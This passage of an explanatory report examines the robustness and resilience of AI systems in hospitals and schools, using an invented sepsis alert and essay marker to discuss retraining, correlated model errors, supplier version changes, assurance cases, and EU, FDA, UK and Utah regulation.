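Automatic retraining can shorten recovery, but robustness results apply only to the version that was tested. A sepsis alert retrained after a winter of flu might produce fewer false alarms but become worse at handling missing blood results. Sáez and colleagues call the loss of useful older patterns "catastrophic forgetting". They also point out that retraining always lags behind events because developers have to wait for confirmed outcomes.

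Starting with the smallest change that fixes the problem is usually safer. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of updates. The simplest adjusts the model for a higher or lower rate of disease and leaves everything else alone. Larger changes alter the weight of some risk factors or add new ones, and the largest rebuilds the whole model. Only 9% of the 390 clinical AI studies reviewed, from March 2020 to December 2021, mentioned any plan for updates. Nearly all those models were still in research, so the figure is weak evidence about products on sale.

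Texas retrained its scoring engine under time pressure during the spring 2024 tests. The state used a random sample of early answers that people had marked, keeping about 15% of the sample aside to check the result. It then rescored every answer so that pupils' marks did not depend on when they took the test. The state wants to retrain earlier in future, but that depends on human markers returning their scores faster.

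A hospital can't rescore last week's alerts, so it should run a retrained model silently beside the old one, repeat the robustness tests and keep the old version ready to restore. Regulators also have rules about which updates a provider can plan in advance.

### Hidden faults and idle staff

A robust system can hide a fault that a fragile one would reveal. Suppose the sepsis alert replaces missing blood results with typical values. When the laboratory link fails, the alert keeps working and its sensitivity drops only slightly, but a small drop can take weeks to detect from patients' outcomes. The system should therefore report the faults it tolerates. If the software counts the values it fills in and reports the count, a technician will know within minutes that the link has failed.

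A dependable system also reduces the number of people who can replace it and how often they practise. Some studies suggest that doctors' unaided performance declines after they start using AI. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. The totals differ, but both are cuts of about two-thirds.

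Sending some random cases to people helps with this. The 10% random sample in Texas gives markers practice on ordinary answers as well as difficult ones. It also provides new training data and a check on the engine.

### Why a second model helps less than expected

If two essay markers each got 10% of marks wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of essays. But language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

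Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the average correlation between models was 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

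If two essay markers had the same correlation, the share of essays that both marked wrongly would be

0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045.

The two models would agree on a wrong mark for 4.5% of the essays, or about 11 of the 240, instead of the two or three expected if their errors were independent. Asking teachers to settle disagreements would then correct about 55% of the first model's errors, instead of 90%. The second model is still useful, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that a mark is right.

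Voting can also be expensive. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had twelve models vote on 3,076 medical questions. The vote was right 88.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. They suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain.

A second model can cover an outage even if it makes the same mistakes as the first, provided the two don't run on the same cloud service. To catch the first model's errors, it needs to use different information. A simple sepsis rule based only on vital signs is less accurate than the alert, but a new blood analyser can't affect it.

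### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact version and time of every request because, they note, companies update hosted models without notice. A school that always used a supplier's "latest" model could mark half its essays with one version and half with another.

Version pinning prevents this. The contract names an exact version, and the supplier agrees not to change it without the deployer's consent. The supplier may still alter the software around the model, so the deployer should regularly rerun a fixed set of past cases. Pinning also delays security fixes, and it lasts only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

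Before switching, the deployer should run both versions on the same cases, count the answers that change in each direction, and repeat the disturbance tests. It also has to reset the abstention threshold, because a confidence threshold of 0.9 might send 10% of essays to teachers with one model and 40% with the next, even if both mark equally well. A school can do all this during the holidays. The hypothetical hospital, with ten sepsis cases a day and a 30-day wait for diagnoses, would need about seven weeks to compare the versions on live patients.

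The contract should therefore guarantee enough notice for these tests and a period when both versions are available. It should also let the deployer export its records, thresholds and settings in a format that other software can read. The Los Angeles schools' experience with AllHere suggests that these terms offer little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt, so a deployer needs to export copies while the supplier is still operating.

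Another option is a model that the deployer can download and keep. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that smaller models, which hospitals can more easily run themselves, scored 8.7 percentage points lower on average than larger ones from the same companies. On questions that could also be asked without answer choices, removing the choices widened the gap from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate what a hospital would lose by falling back on a small model. The smaller models' scores on US licensing questions ranged from 67% to 94%, so the choice of model also matters.

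### Where the next money should go

The invented hospital should next spend money on detecting faults. During the nine-day blood-analyser fault, the alert missed about 11 more patients than usual, and the nurses' four-hourly checks missed about four of those 11. A daily check on average lactate could have shortened the fault to two days and reduced the number of patients missed by both the alert and the nurses from four to one.

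A silent outage is worse. If the alert stopped at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, about seven more patients than usual would not be examined in time. To prevent this, the hospital can send an invented patient's record, with obvious signs of sepsis, through the whole system every 15 minutes and direct the alert to a test phone. If the alert doesn't arrive, a separate timer warns the night site manager. An engineer could build both checks in days, while making the model more robust to lactate changes would cost more and would not help with outages.

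The hospital should next buy the vital-signs rule and run it on a separate computer, because finding three or four extra nurses at night is the weakest part of its plan. If the four-hourly checks caught 60% of the patients the rule missed, the rule would need to find about 63% of cases to keep the ward at its 85% minimum without extra staff. If the checks caught only half, because the rule and the nurses tended to miss the same patients, the rule would need to find 70%. The hospital can estimate these rates from past records before buying anything.

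The school should spend any extra money on teachers' time. It already uses the medium threshold, so teachers mark 60 essays and about seven wrong marks remain among the other 180. Moving to the high threshold would take ten more hours and correct four of them. Re-marking a random 30 of the 180 would take five hours and correct only about one, but it would probably reveal a fault if one had made a fifth of the marks wrong. A second model is cheaper but might misjudge an unfamiliar question in the same way as the first.

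Two teachers would need about two days to mark the 60 uncertain essays and the random 30. If the sample revealed a serious fault, they could mark the remaining 150 in just over three more days, well within the ten school days before results. The school should also save its own copy of every essay on the day of the exam so that the teachers have them to mark.

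## Showing a regulator, hospital or school that both properties hold

A provider can supply most of the evidence for robustness before a sale, but only the hospital or school can show that its service is resilient. It has to update that evidence whenever its staff or fallbacks change. Regulators concentrate on the provider, so a system can meet every legal requirement before anyone has checked whether the hospital or school can cope without it.

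### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Unlike a test report, an assurance case also explains why the test results support the claim and what else must be true for the claim to hold.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. They divide the main claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a record or an inspection. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these trees, marks unfinished claims with a diamond, so a reviewer can see where evidence is missing.

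*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that the main claim identify the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. The case should also list the changes that would require new evidence.

### Two published examples from sepsis treatment

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) wrote a safety case for a model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They focused on one hazard, a sudden large change in the vasopressor dose. In the records of 2,160 patients, doctors had made such a change for 3%, while the original model would have recommended one for 35%.

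The researchers cut the figure to 8% by giving the model information about the previous dose and penalising large jumps during training. In their safety case, they argue that six barriers control the hazard. Four concern the model, including its design and training data. The other two are the clinicians, with their training and procedures, and the infusion pump, which has an alarm.

Jia and colleagues judged that the new model met their requirement to bring the rate close to the doctors'. But the model's 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' 3%. To judge whether that is close enough, a reviewer would need a number that the team had set before the test.

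The University of York has also developed a general method for such arguments, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied it to the AI Clinician, another model that recommends sepsis treatment. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated, and retrained the model with a penalty for each. Doctors had made a dangerous decision at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The retrained model recommended one at 18,929 points, 12% fewer.

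These counts come from the data used to train the model, so they don't show how well it would perform on new patients. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the model in the field. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* describes AMLAS as a way to justify confidence in a machine-learning component within a wider system. A hospital that receives a complete AMLAS case for a model still needs evidence about the rest of the service.

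Jia and colleagues' proposed workflow could supply some of that evidence. The doctor records a dose before seeing the model's recommendation, then makes a final decision. The researchers wanted to see how the model affects doctors' behaviour, but a hospital could also use the first doses to check whether doctors' unaided skill was declining. The researchers suggest no longer recording the first dose once staff trust the model, which would end the record just as doctors were relying more on the model.

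### A short case for the invented sepsis alert

The main claim might be that version 4 of the alert is acceptable for the next 12 months on the hospital's ten wards, with their current blood analyser, monitors and staffing. This claim needs separate supporting claims for robustness and resilience.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: if lactate reads up to 15% too high or low, sensitivity falls by no more than 5 points and false alarms rise by no more than a fifth, overall and in each named group | The same stored cases with and without the error | Provider, with a smaller repeat on the hospital's records | A new model version, or different patients |
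| Resilience: someone responsible learns within an hour that the alert has stopped | Unannounced stops, timed at night and at weekends | Hospital | New phones, rota or site managers |
| Resilience: nurses examine at least 85% of patients with sepsis in time while the alert is off | Results of the vital-signs rule on past records, and drills on the wards | Hospital | Fewer nurses, or a new procedure |
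| Resilience: the service is back to 90% on normal staffing within 12 hours | A timed restoration, followed by a set of stored cases | Hospital and provider | Any update to the alert or its backup |

The provider can test robustness more easily than the hospital because it can use many hospitals' records. Suppose that, of all sepsis cases, the lactate error makes the alert miss 6% that it used to catch and catch 3% that it used to miss. Sensitivity falls by 3 percentage points, and the provider needs about 600 sepsis cases to be 95% confident that the true fall is less than 5 points. The hospital would take two months to collect that many cases, and ten months to collect 600 among patients on beta blockers, who make up a fifth of its cases.

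An honest case may contain a failed claim. In the earlier example of an improved alert, sensitivity fell only from 80% to 77% overall, but from 80% to 69% for patients on beta blockers. The hospital could refuse that version or accept it with a condition, such as having nurses check these patients every two hours instead of every four. If a fifth of its 280 patients take beta blockers, this would add about 17 nursing hours a day. Starting the extra checks only when the daily average of lactate results shifts would take less nursing time. The medical director would have to approve this exception, and the case should still record that the alert is not robust for patients on beta blockers.

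The resilience claims depend on assumptions. Suppose the vital-signs rule finds 66% of sepsis cases in past records. The 85% claim then holds if the nurses' four-hourly checks find 60% of the rest (about 86% in total), but fails if they find only half (83%), so the hospital has to state in its case which figure it assumes and why.

A hospital can run only a few full drills a year, so the resilience claims will always be less certain than the robustness claim. They can also weaken without any change to the software, for example when experienced nurses leave. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes "continuous recertification", in which monitoring prompts a team to update its evidence when conditions change. The hospital could similarly repeat the night drill whenever staffing falls below an agreed level.

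### EU law: what applies and when

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices are in the second group. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI medical devices count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess them, and that the AI Act applies in addition to device law.

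Annex III lists four uses in education:

- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The invented essay marker evaluates learning outcomes and helps decide who enters an advanced course, so it would almost certainly be high-risk. A chatbot that helps a teacher plan lessons usually would not be. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so the earlier date could apply to a triage system.

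According to Orrick, a listed system on the market before December 2027 has to comply with the Act's high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A state school that buys an essay marker in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before those rules protect its pupils.

| Provider's main duties | Deployer's main duties |
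|---|---|
| Manage risks, and design for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Follow the instructions for use |
| Keep technical documents and run a quality management system | Assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act |
| Complete a conformity assessment before sale | Ensure that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, keep its logs, report risks and suspend use if necessary |

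Public bodies, such as state schools, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use most listed systems. But the Act does not set a recovery time for deployers or require them to run drills. EU cybersecurity law requires many hospitals to plan for backups and disaster recovery, but most schools have no such duty.

Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes to conformity, the provider's own internal checks and an assessment by an outside body. Providers of the listed education systems use internal checks, so a school can't assume that anyone independent has tested an essay marker that carries the EU's conformity mark.

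### The missing robustness standard

The AI Act leaves the details of testing to technical standards. The European Commission says authorities will presume that a system complies with the law if it meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must review each standard before listing it.

The standard on robustness is far from that point. Its separate project began only in August 2026. DIN's page for prEN 18229-2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but accuracy has moved to Part 4, which DIN lists with the same start date. Part 1, on logging, went out for formal comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

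DIN lists September 2025 as the start of the Part 2 project and January 2027 as the date of its German draft, 16 months later. If the robustness part took as long, its draft would appear in December 2027, the month in which the duties for listed uses begin. The draft could come sooner, since the committee may be able to reuse text from the combined document. Until then, providers can use existing methods, such as those in the Spanish guide, but without the legal presumption. Buyers should be wary of any supplier that claims to meet "the European robustness standard".

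### The FDA's change plans and its position on monitoring

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI systems. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

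For the sepsis alert, such a plan might let the provider adjust the model for a new blood analyser, as long as the adjusted version passed a paired test on stored results. This would shorten recovery while keeping the robustness evidence up to date. However, the plan covers only the changes it describes, and it does not ensure that the hospital warns the provider about a new analyser.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's priorities for 2026 included finalising similar guidance for medical devices in general. It also says the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review for themselves. A hospital should therefore ask whether the FDA has assessed a product.

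The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled because it is still a recommendation in draft guidance. The January 2025 draft, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says that manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

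An FDA paper described in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* gives a reason for monitoring: many AI devices are assessed mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not effectively predict how the devices will behave in changing real-world conditions. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on regulating generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale, and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

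Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has paid for work on a monitoring system. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are available, and regulators have had no central way to track how they perform in use. A national system could detect a model that is getting worse across many hospitals, but it would be less likely to reveal that one ward has nobody to take over from the AI at night.

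The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) also includes "sunsetting", or planned withdrawal, as a step in an AI device's life. This matters for resilience because a hospital can prepare for a withdrawal it knows about.

### UK standards

England's National Health Service has two clinical-safety standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system. Jia and colleagues reported in 2021 that complying with them required a safety case, but warned that the standards were written for conventional software and did not suit systems that learn from data. Even so, requiring the hospital to make its own safety case suits resilience better than the AI Act's duties do, because the hospital controls the staff and the fallback.

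In January 2025, the Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products used in schools in England, covering matters such as filtering, security and testing. They don't cover older essay-marking software that only measures features of the writing, because it is not generative AI, so a school would have to ask for the same evidence itself.

### What 100 patients in Utah can show

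Utah is testing another approach, in which an AI system gains independence as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

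Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The result shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

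| Patients with no serious error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 3% rate could mean 30 serious errors in every 1,000 patients. If the true rate were 1%, the AI would have about a 37% chance of passing the first stage without a serious error. Passing that stage may be acceptable evidence for mild acne treatments, but it would be weak evidence for drugs that can kill.

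The calculation assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they noticed only 80%, a clean record would show only that the rate was below about 3.7%. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first 100 and that the model stays the same. If the company changed the model after the 60th patient, the remaining 40 cases would show only that the new model's rate was below about 7%.

The later checks also have limits. If an update raised the error rate to 2% and physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would have only a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in any week and would take three weeks on average to see the first.

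This evidence is mostly about ordinary performance. It would show something about robustness only if some patients sent poor photographs, for example, and the reviewers compared those patients' results with the rest. It would show little about resilience, because physicians watching a working system don't learn how patients would get treatment if it stopped.

The state has also limited its own responsibility. Under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months after launch and is not state approval of the technology. The company is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm caused by the AI's output. It must also maintain enough server capacity to keep its data systems continuously available, as applicable, one of the few terms that concern resilience.

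Utah's earlier pilot, for renewing prescriptions, used larger stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Finding no errors in the first 250 would support an upper limit of about 1.2% on the overall error rate. Since the pilot covers 192 drugs, the rate for one of them could still be higher.

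### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the provider test? | The exact version and threshold on offer | "Our latest model" |
| What disturbance, and how strong? | A stated range, with a pass mark set before the test | "Tested on real-world data" |
| Who was in the test? | Results and margins of error for each named group | One average |
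| How many cases did the system pass to staff? | That number, and accuracy on the rest | Accuracy alone |
| How would staff learn of a stop or a slow decline? | A timed, unannounced test of each | A demonstration of a dashboard |
| Who takes over at the worst possible time? | A drill at night or just before results day | A written plan |
| How long does recovery take from the start of the loss? | A timed restoration and a check of the results | A promised response time |
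| What could fail at the same moment? | A drill that removes two systems together | A backup on the same cloud service |
| What would make this evidence out of date? | Named changes, and a person who repeats the tests | "Reviewed regularly" |

The first four questions are mainly for the provider and the next four mainly for the deployer. Both have to answer the last one. A regulator that meets only the provider should treat the deployer's questions as unanswered, and can make approval conditional on the deployer answering them before use.

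### How assurance can mislead

A test report that shows robustness doesn't necessarily show resilience, though a provider may offer it as evidence of both. Forty tests with altered blood results could establish that the sepsis alert is robust, but they wouldn't show that a nurse would come to the patient if the alert stopped working. A promise of 99.9% availability wouldn't show this either. It allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, which could all fall on one night, and a system that gives wrong answers can still count as available.

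A recovery plan that nobody has rehearsed is also weak evidence of resilience. Under Buscemi and colleagues' checks, an assessor could approve backup components and human fallback without seeing either work. A rehearsal would show whether staff could still reach the on-call list or the pupils' essays when the system fails.

Robustness results apply only to the version tested, but buyers can easily miss that results are out of date because the product keeps the same name after an update. The provider already has the test cases and their answers, so repeating the test takes little work. A refusal to repeat it should worry a buyer more than a slightly worse result.

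Several tests may also provide less evidence than they seem to. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering shared causes of failure. If a provider tested the alert at three hospitals that all had the same make of analyser, the three results cover only that make.

### Small schools and clinics

Producing all this evidence could overwhelm a small school. The paired test of 1,000 essays described earlier needs a teacher to mark each one, which takes about 167 hours at ten minutes an essay. If 100 schools shared the work, each would spend less than two hours. The EU's amendment offers small firms simpler technical documents, but this mainly helps suppliers.

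Healthcare already has a model for shared monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes ACR Assess-AI, which helps monitor imaging AI across several facilities. A shared programme can collect enough cases to study small groups of patients, and can warn every member when one finds a fault.

Shared evidence needs separate results for each site. If the sepsis alert's sensitivity fell by 12 points at one of 20 equally large hospitals, the pooled figure would fall by only 0.6 points, which could easily go unnoticed. Members also have to report bad results, but suppliers' contracts may discourage this. A school authority or hospital group could insist on the right to share them when negotiating the purchase.

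Evidence of resilience is harder to share. Schools can use the same drill instructions and learn from each other's mistakes, but one school's successful drill doesn't show that another has teachers free in the week before results. Each institution needs some evidence of its own, in proportion to the stakes. A clinic that uses AI only to draft notes, which a doctor corrects, may need little more than a tested way to write them by hand.

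For the invented school, a reasonable minimum would be to confirm the software version, re-mark 30 randomly chosen essays, and rehearse one failure using its own saved copies. Together these would take seven or eight hours. A school that can't spare a day for this shouldn't use the software's marks to decide who enters the advanced course.
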